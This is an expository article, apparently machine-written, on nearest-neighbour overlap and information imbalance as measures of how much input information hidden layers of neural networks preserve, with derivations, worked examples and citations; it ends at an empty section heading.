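# Nearest-neighbour overlap as a measure of the input information kept in the hidden layers of neural networks

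## What it means for input information to survive in a layer

Nearest-neighbour overlap compares two numerical descriptions of the same set of items. For each item, it counts how many of the few closest items under one description are also among the closest under the other. In the study of neural networks, one description is the raw input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and the other is the numbers that the network computes from that input at a hidden layer. A high overlap means that inputs which started close together are still close together at that layer. Researchers use the measure as evidence of how much of the input the layer still holds. The strength of that evidence depends on what "still holds" means. The phrase has at least three meanings, and a layer can hold the input in one sense but not in another.

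### Layers and representations

A neural network is a chain of functions, or maps. Each link in the chain, a layer, takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, adds constants, and usually passes every result through a simple curve, the activation function. The list that comes out is the next layer's input. If X is the input and T₁, T₂ and so on are the outputs of successive layers, the whole network is

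X → T₁ → T₂ → … → T_L.

Training adjusts the network's weights, which then stay fixed. An ordinary trained network is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same numbers at every layer. The layers between the input and the final output are called hidden layers.

A representation is the list of activation values that one layer produces for one input. A list of 512 numbers gives the coordinates of a point in a space of 512 dimensions, so a thousand photographs form a cloud of a thousand points in the space of pixels and another cloud in the space of each layer. As Vicente (2019) describes in *The many faces of deep learning*, a layer's weighted sums stretch the cloud in some directions and squeeze it in others, the constants shift it, and the activation function bends it. Some activation functions fold it. The absolute value, for example, sends −2 and 2 to the same number,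 so two halves of the cloud land on top of each other.

In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each layer produces one list of numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). An analyst must choose whether to treat all of these lists as the layer's representation or only one, often the list for the last token.

### Mutual information, and why it can only fall

Folding destroys information in an obvious sense. Vicente's example is addition: from the result 7 nobody can tell whether the inputs were 3 and 4 or 2 and 5. Mutual information, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, puts a number on this. It is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

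I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T).

H(X) is the entropy of the input, the uncertainty about it before the layer is observed, and H(X|T) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Identifying one of 4,096 equally likely inputs takes 12 yes-or-no questions, so H(X) is 12 bits. If a layer sends every input to its own point, the representation identifies the input and the mutual information is 12 bits. If the layer merges the inputs in pairs, one more question is needed to tell the two inputs in a pair apart, so the mutual information drops to 11 bits. If the layer sends every input to a single point, the mutual information is zero.

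Along the chain these values can never rise. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, write the rule out layer by layer:

I(X;T₁) ≥ I(X;T₂) ≥ … ≥ I(X;T_L).

This is the data-processing inequality. It holds because the network computes T₂ only from T₁, so anyone who has T₁ could compute T₂ and would learn nothing new about the input from it. Once a layer gives two inputs the same representation, no later layer can distinguish them.

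In ordinary deterministic networks, we cannot track the loss of input information simply by computing the mutual information at each layer.

### Why the number says so little about a deterministic network

In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) point out that a network with strictly increasing activation functions, such as tanh or the sigmoid, sends different inputs to different points for all but a vanishingly small set of weights. For the 4,096 inputs, the mutual information is therefore 12 bits (8.3 in the natural-logarithm units they use) at every hidden layer, both before and after training. Narrowing the layers doesn't change this, because a real number has unlimited digits and a layer can carry information about the input in arbitrarily fine variations of its values. For example, 37 and 52 can be stored without loss in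 the single number 37.52.

With continuous inputs, the mutual information between a layer's input and output is infinite. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) gives a short proof based on dividing the range of the layer's output into n cells of equal probability. The input determines which cell the output falls in, so input and output share at least log₂ n bits. That is 10 bits for 1,024 cells and about 20 for a million, and n can be made as large as we like. The general definition of mutual information takes the upper limit over all such divisions, which in this case is infinite.

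The data-processing inequality therefore becomes 12 ≥ 12 ≥ 12, or ∞ ≥ ∞ ≥ ∞. It holds, but it doesn't distinguish a layer from which the input is easy to read from one that scrambles the input beyond any practical use.

There are exceptions, but they are of limited help. ReLU, a very common activation function, replaces every negative number with zero and so can merge inputs; *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) treats it as a slightly different case with its own problems. Computers also work with finite precision, so a 32-bit activation can take at most 2³² values, which in principle makes mutual information finite and exactly computable. Lorenzen and his co-authors therefore trained networks whose activations could take only a few levels. They could then observe some loss in small networks, but larger ones with many neurons per layer lost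 nothing even at low precision. This is because even ten neurons with 16 levels each have about a trillion joint states, far more than are needed to keep 4,096 inputs apart.

Researchers can also make the mutual information finite by adding random noise to the activations or sorting them into bins. The value then depends partly on the noise or bins, which is why researchers have long disagreed about how to estimate mutual information in networks.

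### A photograph and its encrypted copy

Suppose someone encrypts a collection of photographs with a single secret key. The key is fixed, like a network's weights, so the same photograph always gives the same encrypted copy. Does the information in the photograph survive in that copy?

In principle, an encrypted copy of a photograph keeps all the information in the original, because decryption has to recover it. Encryption must therefore be injective, meaning that it never turns two different photographs into the same copy, and the mutual information between photographs and copies is as high as it can be.

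Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that a standard decoder-only transformer, the type that generates text from left to right, almost surely gives different prompts different last-token representations. Their proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' representations as a function of the model's weights. Because they assume the model's components are smooth, this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. They give one setting of the weights where the distance is above zero, so the second case holds. Randomly drawn weights therefore fall outside that set with probability one, and they show that a finite number of ordinary training steps cannot move the weights into it. In billions of tests on six models, they found no two prompts with the same representation.

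This is consistent with the folding picture, because prompts of limited length from a finite vocabulary are isolated points, and folding a sheet of paper with a few thousand dots on it will almost never put one dot exactly on another. The guarantee can still fail if rounding the activations merges prompts, or if two tokens have identical starting vectors. It is also weak, since injectivity requires only that the distance between two representations is not zero. The distance may be very small, and it need not reflect how similar the prompts were.

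Now take away the key. A person looking at the encrypted copy sees noise, and an image classifier does no better than guessing. The information is there and nobody can use it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, built a measure around this gap. One first fixes a family V of permitted predictors, for instance all linear ones. The usable information that X carries about some target Y is then

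I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X),

where H_V(Y) is the smallest average prediction error (in logarithmic units) that any member of V can reach without seeing X, and H_V(Y|X) is the smallest it can reach with X in hand. If V contains every possible function, the formula gives back Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with a fixed Gaussian error, it gives, up to scale, the familiar R², the share of the target's variance that a linear regression explains. What a decoder of limited power can recover from a representation goes by the name decodable information here.

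Decodable information does not obey the data-processing inequality, because processing can increase it. Decrypting a message, for example, raises what a reader can get out of it from almost nothing to everything. Similarly, a deep layer can make an image's label easier to decode than it was from the pixels. A statement about decodable information is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the decoder. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) reconstructed the inputs of individual layers in image networks from those layers' outputs. Where a layer was a real bottleneck, larger decoders kept recovering more, so Spiridonov et al. treat their scores as lower bounds.

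How much input text can be recovered from the same model depends on the decoder. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried to reconstruct ten-token prompts from the last-layer representations of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Their program searches for a vector that reproduces the observed representation, then tests the nearest real tokens. It recovered 35.0% of prompts exactly with 600 search steps and 100 candidate tokens per position, 66.9% with 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidates, and 97.5% with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. The samples ranged from 100 to 450 prompts, but the gaps are far too large to be explained by sample size. The method of Nikolaou's group, which tests real tokens at every step, recovered all 100 prompts in its test on the same model. All of these searches also need the model's weights, the counterpart of the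 secret key.

The remaining meaning of "survives" concerns the similarities between inputs. Two photographs that differ in one pixel are almost the same point in pixel space, and each will be the other's nearest neighbour. Suppose both are encrypted with the same key. *A Color Image Encryption Scheme Using an Enhanced One-Dimensional Chaotic Map* gives the targets for such ciphers. Between the two encrypted copies, 99.6094% of the pixel values should differ, and the average difference should be 33.4635% of the full brightness range. Two images of independent random pixels would give the same figures; the first is 255/256, the probability that two random values out of 256 differ. After encryption, the two photographs are therefore about as far apart as any two unrelated pictures in the collection. The distances no longer show which photographs were similar, although every photograph can still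 be recovered.

### What overlap measures

Neighbourhood overlap is the average fraction of an input's nearest neighbours that are the same in two spaces. It directly measures only whether distances still reflect which inputs are similar. For the encrypted photographs, the overlap would be at chance level even though encryption loses no information.

Neighbour overlap can also misjudge how much information survives. If every photograph is shrunk to a thumbnail, pictures that looked alike will mostly still look alike, so many neighbours stay the same, but no decoder can recover the lost detail. If instead the brightness of one corner pixel is multiplied by a million, a linear decoder can undo the change with a single division, but the neighbours change because the distances now depend almost entirely on that pixel.

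The maps that trained networks compute are mostly continuous, and as Vicente notes, a continuous map sends neighbouring points to neighbouring points. However, this holds only for sufficiently small neighbourhoods, and the nearest neighbours in a real dataset may be much too far apart for it to apply. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how closely distances and information are related in practice.

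Experiments so far give little reason to assume that geometric measures of a layer track its mutual information with the input. In *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026) trained around 500 networks with built-in noise, which keeps mutual information finite, and compared mutual information with how tightly the representations of each class cluster. Earlier work had suggested that tight clusters go with low information about the input. In networks with learned, input-dependent noise, they found the reverse. The rank correlation between mutual information and cluster spread was −0.75 on training data, so tighter clusters went with more information. In networks with random multiplicative noise, the link was weaker and changed sign across three training configurations (−0.54, 0.27 and 0.37). Cluster tightness differs from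 neighbourhood overlap, and they warn that their conclusions depend on the estimators they used. Still, their advice not to use geometry and information interchangeably applies equally to neighbour counts.

Overlap is still attractive because it needs only the distances between points, not a decoder, noise or an estimate of a probability distribution. The question is when a high or low overlap is evidence about whether an input can be recovered from a layer, either in principle or by a practical decoder.

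## How neighbourhood overlap is calculated

The calculation needs a sample of inputs, a distance in each of the two spaces, and a number k. To compare the input with one layer:

1. Choose N inputs, say 10,000 photographs, run them through the network and store the layer's representation of each one.
2. Compute the distance from every input to every other input, once between the raw inputs and once between the representations.
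3. For each input, list its k nearest neighbours in the input space and its k nearest neighbours in the layer.
4. Count the inputs that appear on both lists and divide by k.
5. Average the N fractions.

The result ranges from 0, where no input keeps any of its neighbours, to 1, where every input keeps all of them. The calculation compares only the lists of neighbours, so the two spaces can have different numbers of dimensions and different units. Rotating a layer's points, or multiplying all their coordinates by the same number, does not change the result.

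An input must not count as its own neighbour. If it did, every input would have at least one match, and at k = 10 the score could never fall below 0.1. Distances can also tie, for instance when a layer gives several inputs the same representation. *To Align or Not To Align* (Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić, 2026) therefore excludes each input from its own neighbour list and breaks ties by a fixed rule.

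Hryniowski and Wong (2020), in *Inter-layer Information Similarity Assessment of Deep Neural Networks*, used one-way neighbour lists of fixed length. Each input has k nearest neighbours, but an outlier may be on no other input's list. They also considered alternatives. Counting only mutual pairs would leave some inputs with no neighbours. Counting a pair when either input is on the other's list could give some inputs orders of magnitude more neighbours than others. A fixed radius has a similar problem, since a radius wide enough to give an extreme outlier one neighbour may connect other points to the whole sample.

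### The formula and its versions

Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, gave the measure its name and a compact formula. For each layer l they fill an N × N table of zeros and ones, the adjacency matrix Aˡ. The entry Aˡᵢⱼ is 1 if input j is among the k nearest neighbours of input i at layer l, and 0 otherwise. They use ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance; other distances can give other results. The overlap between layers l and m is

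χ(l, m) = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/k) Σⱼ Aˡᵢⱼ Aᵐᵢⱼ.

The product Aˡᵢⱼ Aᵐᵢⱼ equals 1 only when j is a neighbour of i in both layers. The inner sum therefore counts the shared neighbours of input i, and the outer sum averages over all inputs.

If m is the raw input, the formula gives the input overlap of layer l. If m is the output layer, it shows how closely layer l's grouping of the inputs already matches the output layer's. If m is the next layer, it shows how much each input's neighbours change between the two layers.

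The input overlap has to be computed directly, because the overlaps between adjacent layers don't determine it. Suppose each layer shares 95% of its neighbours with the layer before. If a random 5% are lost at every layer and none ever return, 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of the original neighbours remain after 20 layers. But if the same 5% drop out and return at alternate layers, the input overlap never falls below 95%.

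The label overlap uses a different second matrix, whose entry is 1 if inputs i and j belong to the same class. The formula then gives the average fraction of an input's k neighbours in layer l that share its label. If k is larger than the number of other inputs in a class, even a layer that sorts the classes perfectly can't reach 1. Doimo and colleagues took 300 images from each of 300 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and set k to 30, a tenth of the class size. Of the 89,999 other images, 299 share a given image's class, so a layer unrelated to the labels would score about 0.003. With ten equal classes it would score about 0.1, so a label overlap is hard to interpret without knowing the number of classes.

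### Five inputs on a line

Take the inputs 0, 1, 3, 7 and 12, and a layer with one neuron that computes f(x) = |x − 4.2|. The layer folds the line at 4.2. With k = 2, and with each point named by its original value, the lists are:

| Input | Value in the layer | Neighbours in the input space | Neighbours in the layer | Shared | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 | 1, 3 | 1, 7 | 1 | 1/2 |
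| 1 | 3.2 | 0, 3 | 7, 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1, 0 | 7, 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 7 | 2.8 | 3, 12 | 1, 0 | none | 0 |
| 12 | 7.8 | 7, 3 | 0, 1 | none | 0 |

The mean is 0.3. Input 7 causes most of the loss of neighbours. It started on the far side of the fold and ends up between 1 and 3, where it replaces an old neighbour on each of the lists for 0, 1 and 3. It also loses both of its own old neighbours.

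Each input has four possible neighbours, so two lists of two drawn at random share one neighbour on average, an overlap of 0.5. The layer scores below this chance level, yet it has lost no information about these five inputs. Its five values are all different, so the mutual information is log₂ 5, about 2.3 bits, before and after the fold.

### Chance level and calibration

The same reasoning works for any sample. If the two spaces have nothing to do with each other, each of an input's k neighbours in the layer has a probability of k/(N − 1) of also being on its input list. The expected overlap is therefore

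k/(N − 1).

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* for independent representations with distinct distances. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, the overlap expected by chance is just under 0.01. The software paper *DADApy* (2022), by Glielmo, Macocco and colleagues, treats an overlap of zero as complete independence, which is accurate enough when k is much smaller than N but badly wrong for the five points above.

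The ratio k/N sets the scale of the comparison, meaning the share of the sample that counts as near. Changing either k or N therefore changes the scale. A larger k also raises the overlap expected by chance, so overlaps at different k are not directly comparable. Hryniowski and Wong compared the layers of LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits, with k at 15, 100, 6,000 and 12,000. The similarity between layers rose as k increased to 6,000, then fell at 12,000. Each digit has about 6,000 examples, so with 12,000 neighbours about half of every list must come from other digits, and recognising digits depends less on keeping those neighbours in order. At k = N − 1, every list contains every other input, so the overlap is 1 for any two spaces.

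Chance affects overlap less than it affects many other similarity measures. Centered kernel alignment, for example, compares all pairwise similarities at once, and the score expected by chance grows with the number of neurons in a layer. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching texts. When they corrected for chance, the alignment score's correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap at k = 10 stayed near 0.85.

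Their correction, which they call calibration, works for overlap as follows:

1. Keep one space fixed and shuffle the rows of the other, so that each input is paired with some other input's representation.
2. Compute the overlap of the shuffled pairs, and repeat. They use 200 shuffles.
3. Put the 200 shuffled scores and the real score in order, and take the 191st of the 201 as the threshold τ. This corresponds to a 5% significance level.
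4. If the real score s is at or below τ, report 0. Otherwise report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), which leaves a perfect score at 1.

The p-value is the share of all scores, including the real one, that are at least as high as the real score. With 200 shuffles it can't be smaller than 1/201. The five-point layer gets a calibrated score of 0, since 0.3 is below even the average of the shuffled scores.

Choosing the highest overlap from many layers, say 100, requires a further correction because the highest score will tend to be high partly by chance. Gröger and colleagues apply each shuffle to all layers, take the highest score, and compare the real maximum with these shuffled maxima. The procedure also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. Frames from the same few videos are not, so shuffles of grouped data have to take the groups into account. Calibration can show that a layer is related to the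 input, but it doesn't show how much overlap counts as a lot. A score of 0 also doesn't establish that the input information is gone, as the five points show.

Some studies report the Jaccard index instead, which divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of different names on the two lists together. Hryniowski and Wong used this version. If one input has overlap o, its lists share ok names and contain 2k − ok different ones, so its Jaccard index is

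o/(2 − o).

In the example, the five values are 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.2. Converting the average overlap instead would give 0.3/1.7, or about 0.18. The formula holds for each input separately, so converting a published average gives only an approximate result. For low scores, the Jaccard index is roughly half the overlap.

### Older scores for flat maps of data

Shared-neighbour counts come from dimensionality reduction and were later applied to hidden layers. Dimensionality reduction turns data with hundreds of coordinates into a map with two or three, and the counts help users check whether points that are close on the map are also close in the original data. *A New Method for Performance Analysis in Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction* (2017) traces the first such scores to work on self-organising maps, a technique from 1982, and lists several rank-based scores from the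 2000s.

One of these, Q_NX(K), is the same measure under another name. *How to Evaluate Dimensionality Reduction?* (Lueks, Mokbel and colleagues, 2011) describes it as the average fraction of a point's K nearest neighbours that are still among its K nearest after the reduction. Subtracting K/(N − 1), the score of a random map, gives the local continuity meta-criterion that Chen and Buja published in 2009. This correction for chance is therefore older than the use of overlap on neural networks.

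Lueks and colleagues also identified a weakness that applies here. The number K determines both which neighbours matter and what counts as an error. A neighbour can fall from first place to Kth without penalty, but one that falls from Kth to (K + 1)th counts as lost. They illustrate this with a row of 20 evenly spaced points in which adjacent points swap places. No rank changes by more than 4, so the order is almost intact, yet for every K they consider, some neighbour crosses the boundary and lowers the score.

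It helps to compute the overlap at many values of k, because an overlap of 1 at a single k shows only that each point has the same k nearest neighbours in both spaces, not that they are in the same order. If the overlap is 1 at every k, each point ranks all the others in the same order in both spaces. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), this is equivalent to every question of the form "is a closer to b or to c?" having the same answer in both spaces, provided that no two distances from the same point are equal.

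Another weakness is that overlap has no direction. Both lists have length k, so for every neighbour an input loses in the layer it gains a false one, and exchanging the two spaces leaves the score unchanged. Trustworthiness and continuity, a pair of scores from 2001, deal with this by asking how far the exchanged neighbours moved. As given in *Trustworthy Dimensionality Reduction* (2024), with N for the number of points,

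trustworthiness = 1 − 2/[Nk(2N − 3k − 1)] × Σᵢ Σⱼ (rᵢⱼ − k).

Here j runs over the false neighbours of point i, which are on its list in the map but not in the original data, and rᵢⱼ is j's rank in the original data. A false neighbour just outside the original list adds 1 to the penalty, and the point farthest from i in the original data adds N − 1 − k. Continuity penalises lost neighbours in the same way, using their ranks in the map. With a layer in place of the map, trustworthiness shows whether closeness in the layer implies closeness in the input.

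### Information imbalance

Glielmo, Zeni and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking the information content of distance measures*, built a score around this question of direction. From each point i, rank all the others by distance, so that the nearest has rank 1, the next rank 2, and so on up to N − 1. Do this in both spaces, A and B. Then take each point's nearest neighbour in A, look up that neighbour's rank in B, and average:

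Δ(A → B) = 2⟨rank in B | nearest in A⟩/N.

If the nearest neighbour in A is always also nearest in B, the average rank is 1 and Δ is 2/N, which is close to zero in a large sample. If the spaces are unrelated, the neighbour's rank in B is equally likely to be anything from 1 to N − 1, so the average is N/2 and Δ is 1. Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025) confirmed this second result on real representations in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*. When they shuffled the pairing between sentences and their translations, Δ went to 1 at every layer.

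Unlike overlap, the imbalance measures how far a neighbour has moved in the ranking, not only whether it has left the list. In a sample of 10,000, an imbalance of 0.1 means that a point's nearest neighbour in A has an average rank of 500 in B. At k = 10, the overlap between these two spaces could be almost zero even though neighbours in A are still, on average, fairly close in B.

Published formulas differ slightly. Acevedo and colleagues divide by N − 1 instead of N. In *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) count ranks from 0 and adjust the divisor. These differences are negligible for thousands of inputs. In *Robust inference of causality in high-dimensional dynamical processes from the Information Imbalance*, Del Tatto, Fortunato and colleagues (2023) average over the k nearest neighbours in A instead of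 using only the first. They point out that this score is equivalent to L, a measure Chicharro and Andrzejak proposed in 2009 for coupled dynamical systems.

### Four relations between two spaces

Δ(A → B) and Δ(B → A) can differ, so using both distinguishes cases that a symmetric score would merge. Glielmo and colleagues illustrate this with points from a three-dimensional Gaussian whose spread along z is a tenth of its spread along x and y. They measure distances with some of the coordinates left out.

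- **Equivalent.** Distances in xyz and distances in xy give almost the same neighbours, since z hardly varies. Both imbalances are near 0. In a much denser sample z would start to decide which point is nearest, but the imbalance would stay small because the neighbours would still come from the same small region.
- **Independent.** The x coordinate reveals nothing about y, and both imbalances are near 1.
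- **One contains the other.** Points that are close in xyz are also close in x, so Δ(xyz → x) is low. Points that are close in x may be far apart in y, so Δ(x → xyz) is high.
- **Partly shared.** For this they use a four-dimensional cloud with equal spread in every direction, and compare the first three coordinates with the last three. Each space has two coordinates in common with the other and one of its own, so both imbalances take the same intermediate value.

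### Which direction shows whether the input survives

Suppose the input has coordinates x, y and z, and a layer keeps only x. The imbalance from input to layer is low because the whole input is enough to predict x, even though the layer has lost y and z. The imbalance from layer to input, Δ(layer → input), reflects that loss, so it is the appropriate measure of whether the layer preserves the input.

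A simple decoder could take a representation, find the most similar one in a stored collection, and return the corresponding input. Δ(layer → input) measures how far down the list of the original input's true neighbours the returned input is.

A layer that folds its input shows the asymmetry. If inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the layer computes |x|, inputs that are close together stay close, so Δ(input → layer) approaches 0 in a large sample. In the other direction, the nearest neighbour of x in the layer is equally likely to come from either side of zero. If it comes from the opposite side, its input is near −x, and on average two thirds of the sample is closer to x than −x is. Half of the neighbours therefore have a relative rank near 0 and the other half average 2/3. The mean is 1/3, and Δ(layer → input), which is twice the mean, approaches 2/3.

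Five points are too few for the exact values of Δ to mean much, but the two values in this example differ in the same direction. From layer to input, the nearest neighbours have ranks 1, 3, 3, 3 and 4, so Δ = 2 × 2.8/5 = 1.12. From input to layer, the ranks are 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3, so Δ = 0.88.

In a test on artificial data, Acevedo and colleagues drew 2,500 ten-dimensional Gaussian vectors X and computed Y from them by a linear map plus noise, varying how many of the ten dimensions the map kept. Neighbourhood overlap and two other symmetric scores tracked the general loss of agreement between X and Y as the map kept fewer dimensions. Only the information imbalance showed that X predicts Y better than Y predicts X.

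*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) computes the imbalance from each layer of a language model to the first layer. Where the imbalance is high, texts that are nearest neighbours in the later layer were far apart in the first. Cheng and colleagues conclude that such layers "no longer contain the information encoded in the initial representation of the sequence". The measurement supports only the weaker claim that distances in those layers no longer reflect the initial distances.

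### A lower bound in terms of information

The imbalance has a formal link to information theory. For two points i and j, let c_B be the fraction of the sample that lies closer to i than j does, measured in B. For a very large sample, this is the rank of j divided by N. If j is a random point, c_B is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. If j is very close to i in A, and A is informative about B, c_B will usually be small. Glielmo and colleagues define the imbalance as twice the average of c_B for pairs that are arbitrarily close in A.

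Del Tatto and colleagues derived the bound, and Umar and colleagues write it as

Δ(A → B) ≳ 2 exp(−D − 1).

D is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it compares the distribution of distances in B for pairs of points that almost coincide in A with the distribution for all pairs. D is zero if closeness in A makes no difference to distances in B, and large if closeness in A almost determines them.

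The bound holds because, among all distributions of a positive quantity with mean m, the exponential distribution has the highest entropy, 1 + ln m. For pairs that are close in A, the entropy of c_B is −D, because the comparison distribution is uniform. If m is the mean of c_B for those pairs, then −D ≤ 1 + ln m, so m ≥ exp(−D − 1). Since Δ = 2m, Δ is at least 2 exp(−D − 1).

Rearranged, the formula says what a measured imbalance guarantees:

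D ≳ ln(2/Δ) − 1.

An imbalance of 0.1 guarantees at least about 2.0 nats, or 2.9 bits, of information. Above 2/e, about 0.74, the imbalance guarantees no information, but this doesn't show that information is missing. This information concerns distances between pairs of inputs, and D is not the mutual information between an input and its representation.

Umar and colleagues, whose main subject is training on wrong labels, worked out D for two Gaussian variables x and y with correlation ρ:

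D = −½ ln(1 − ρ²) − ½ρ².

In this case the imbalance has an exact value too. It is twice the probability that a random third point lies closer in y than the nearest neighbour in x does, which for a large sample comes to 1 − (2/π) arcsin(ρ²/√(3 − 2ρ²)). The two can be compared directly:

| Correlation ρ | Lower bound | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
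| 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

The bound is loose for weakly related variables and tight for strongly related ones, as Umar and colleagues also found in simulations. The table also shows that an imbalance of about 0.5 does not mean that half the information is lost. At a correlation of 0.9, a straight line through the data explains 81% of the variance, but the imbalance is still 0.52.

Their other example is a signal of d independent Gaussian coordinates with added noise, where λ is the ratio of signal to noise. Here

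D = (d/2)[ln(1 + λ) − λ/(1 + λ)].

With 100 coordinates and equal amounts of signal and noise, the bound is about 0.00005, which is too low to restrict the imbalance much. The formula also assumes that nearest neighbours almost coincide. Among 1,000 such signals, the sample size Umar and colleagues used in their simulation, the nearest neighbour is roughly four fifths as far away as a typical point, and the measured imbalance is well above the bound unless the noise is weak. They leave the bound's behaviour in high-dimensional spaces, where hidden representations lie, to future work.

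## What overlap can imply about information, in theory

Overlap can make the loss of information look larger or smaller than it is, as with the amplified pixel and the thumbnails. Two small calculations show how large these errors can be.

### A stretched plane

Suppose the inputs are points on a plane, and a layer multiplies their horizontal coordinate by a factor a, greater than 1, and leaves the vertical coordinate unchanged. Dividing the horizontal coordinate by a recovers the input, so the layer loses no information.

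We can find the overlap if we assume that the points are spread evenly around each input, that k is large enough for the number of points in a region to be proportional to its area, and that k/N is small enough for each neighbourhood to be tiny compared with the whole dataset.

1. In the input space, the k nearest neighbours fill a disc. Choose units in which its radius is 1.
2. In the layer, the k nearest neighbours also fill a disc. Traced back to the original plane, this disc is an ellipse a times as tall as it is wide, because a horizontal step now counts a times as much as a vertical one.
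3. The disc and the ellipse both contain k points, so they have the same area. The ellipse therefore has half-width 1/√a and half-height √a.
4. The overlap is the area that the two shapes share, divided by π, the area of the disc.

The circle and the ellipse cross where a line from the centre makes an angle of arctan √a with the horizontal. In directions steeper than this the circle is the inner curve, and these parts of the shared region have a total area of 2 arctan(1/√a). In flatter directions the ellipse is the inner curve, and integrating over them gives the same area again. Hence

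overlap = (4/π) arctan(1/√a).

| Stretch a | Overlap |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.13 |

In every row, a linear decoder recovers each input exactly. Squeezing one axis has the same effect on overlap as stretching the other, since shrinking the width by a factor of 4 is the same as stretching the height by 4 and then shrinking everything by 4.

Stretching a plane by 10% along one axis replaces only about 3% of a point's nearest neighbours, but this share grows with the number of dimensions. In 100 dimensions, under the same idealised assumptions, stretching half of the axes by 10% replaces about a quarter of the neighbours. Most points in a high-dimensional ball lie close to its surface, so a small change in distance moves many of them across it.

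Unequal stretching also hides agreement between real representations. Hoy, Lutterbach and colleagues (2026), in *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability*, used vision models from five families and images of the same 16,384 astronomical objects from two sky surveys. On held-out objects, the overlap between the two surveys' representations averaged 0.022 at k = 10, against about 0.003 by chance. Fitting a linear map, plus a constant shift, from one survey's representations to the other's raised the overlap to 0.042. Most of that gain must come from correcting unequal stretching, because it remained when they removed the shift, and they measured closeness by the angle between representations, which rotation and uniform rescaling cannot change. The overlap was still low, so a single linear map explains only part of the mismatch.

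### A thin coordinate

The opposite error occurs when a layer deletes a coordinate that hardly varies. In the three-dimensional Gaussian that Glielmo and colleagues used, z accounts for 0.5% of the total variance, so deleting it barely changes the neighbours but still erases whatever information z carried.

For an exact case, let the inputs lie on two parallel square sheets with sides of length 1, a distance g apart. Each sheet holds half of the inputs, and the sheet gives the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a photograph shows a cat. A layer now deletes the coordinate that separates the sheets, which loses exactly one bit per input. Under the same assumptions as for the stretched plane, the overlap is

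1 − πg²N/(4k),

until it reaches one half, where it stays. For a gap of 0.01 and k = 100:

| Number of inputs N | Overlap | Information lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 1 bit |
| 100,000 | 0.92 | 1 bit |
| 300,000 | 0.76 | 1 bit |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 1 bit |

With 10,000 inputs, the 100 nearest neighbours lie within a distance of about 0.056, more than five times the gap, so they come from both sheets before and after the deletion. With a million inputs, the neighbours in the input space all lie on the input's own sheet, but half of the neighbours in the layer come from the other sheet. If the deleted coordinate varies continuously, the overlap eventually falls to zero as inputs are added, because the neighbours in the layer come from the coordinate's whole range, while those in the input space come from a narrower and narrower part of it.

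The deletion becomes visible only when the distance to the kth neighbour shrinks to about the spread of the deleted coordinate. Real datasets may never be dense enough for this. If the data vary in d independent directions, halving the neighbour distance takes about 2ᵈ times as many inputs, or about a million times as many for d = 20.

### Changes that leave the neighbours alone

Like rotation and uniform rescaling, shifting or mirroring all of a layer's points or reordering its neurons leaves the straight-line neighbours unchanged. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) survey these transformations in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* and note that general invertible linear maps, such as the one that stretched the plane, preserve neither distances nor angles. If closeness is measured by the angle between two representations, a shift can change the neighbours because it moves the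 points relative to the origin.

Overlap also doesn't change when a strictly increasing function, such as squaring, is applied to the distances. The function may differ from one input to the next, because each neighbour list ranks distances from a single input. A perfect overlap therefore doesn't imply equal distances. *Recovering metric from full ordinal information* (2015) notes that in a general metric space, even knowing which of any two distances is larger isn't enough to determine the distances. *From Plato to Aristotle* includes a proof that two representations can have identical neighbour lists at every k while another similarity score, centered kernel alignment, is close to zero. With 1,024 inputs that effectively vary along ten directions, the alignment can be as low as about 0.1.

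Researchers disagree about whether a similarity measure should ignore invertible linear maps. Klabunde and colleagues describe the argument that it should, because the next layer can undo such a map without changing what the network does. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) argues that it should not, partly because all full-rank representations would count as equivalent if a layer had more neurons than the sample has inputs. An invertible linear map should not affect whether an input can be recovered, so overlap's sensitivity to such maps is a weakness when measuring recoverability. That sensitivity is useful for studying how a layer arranges its inputs.

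### The crossing law

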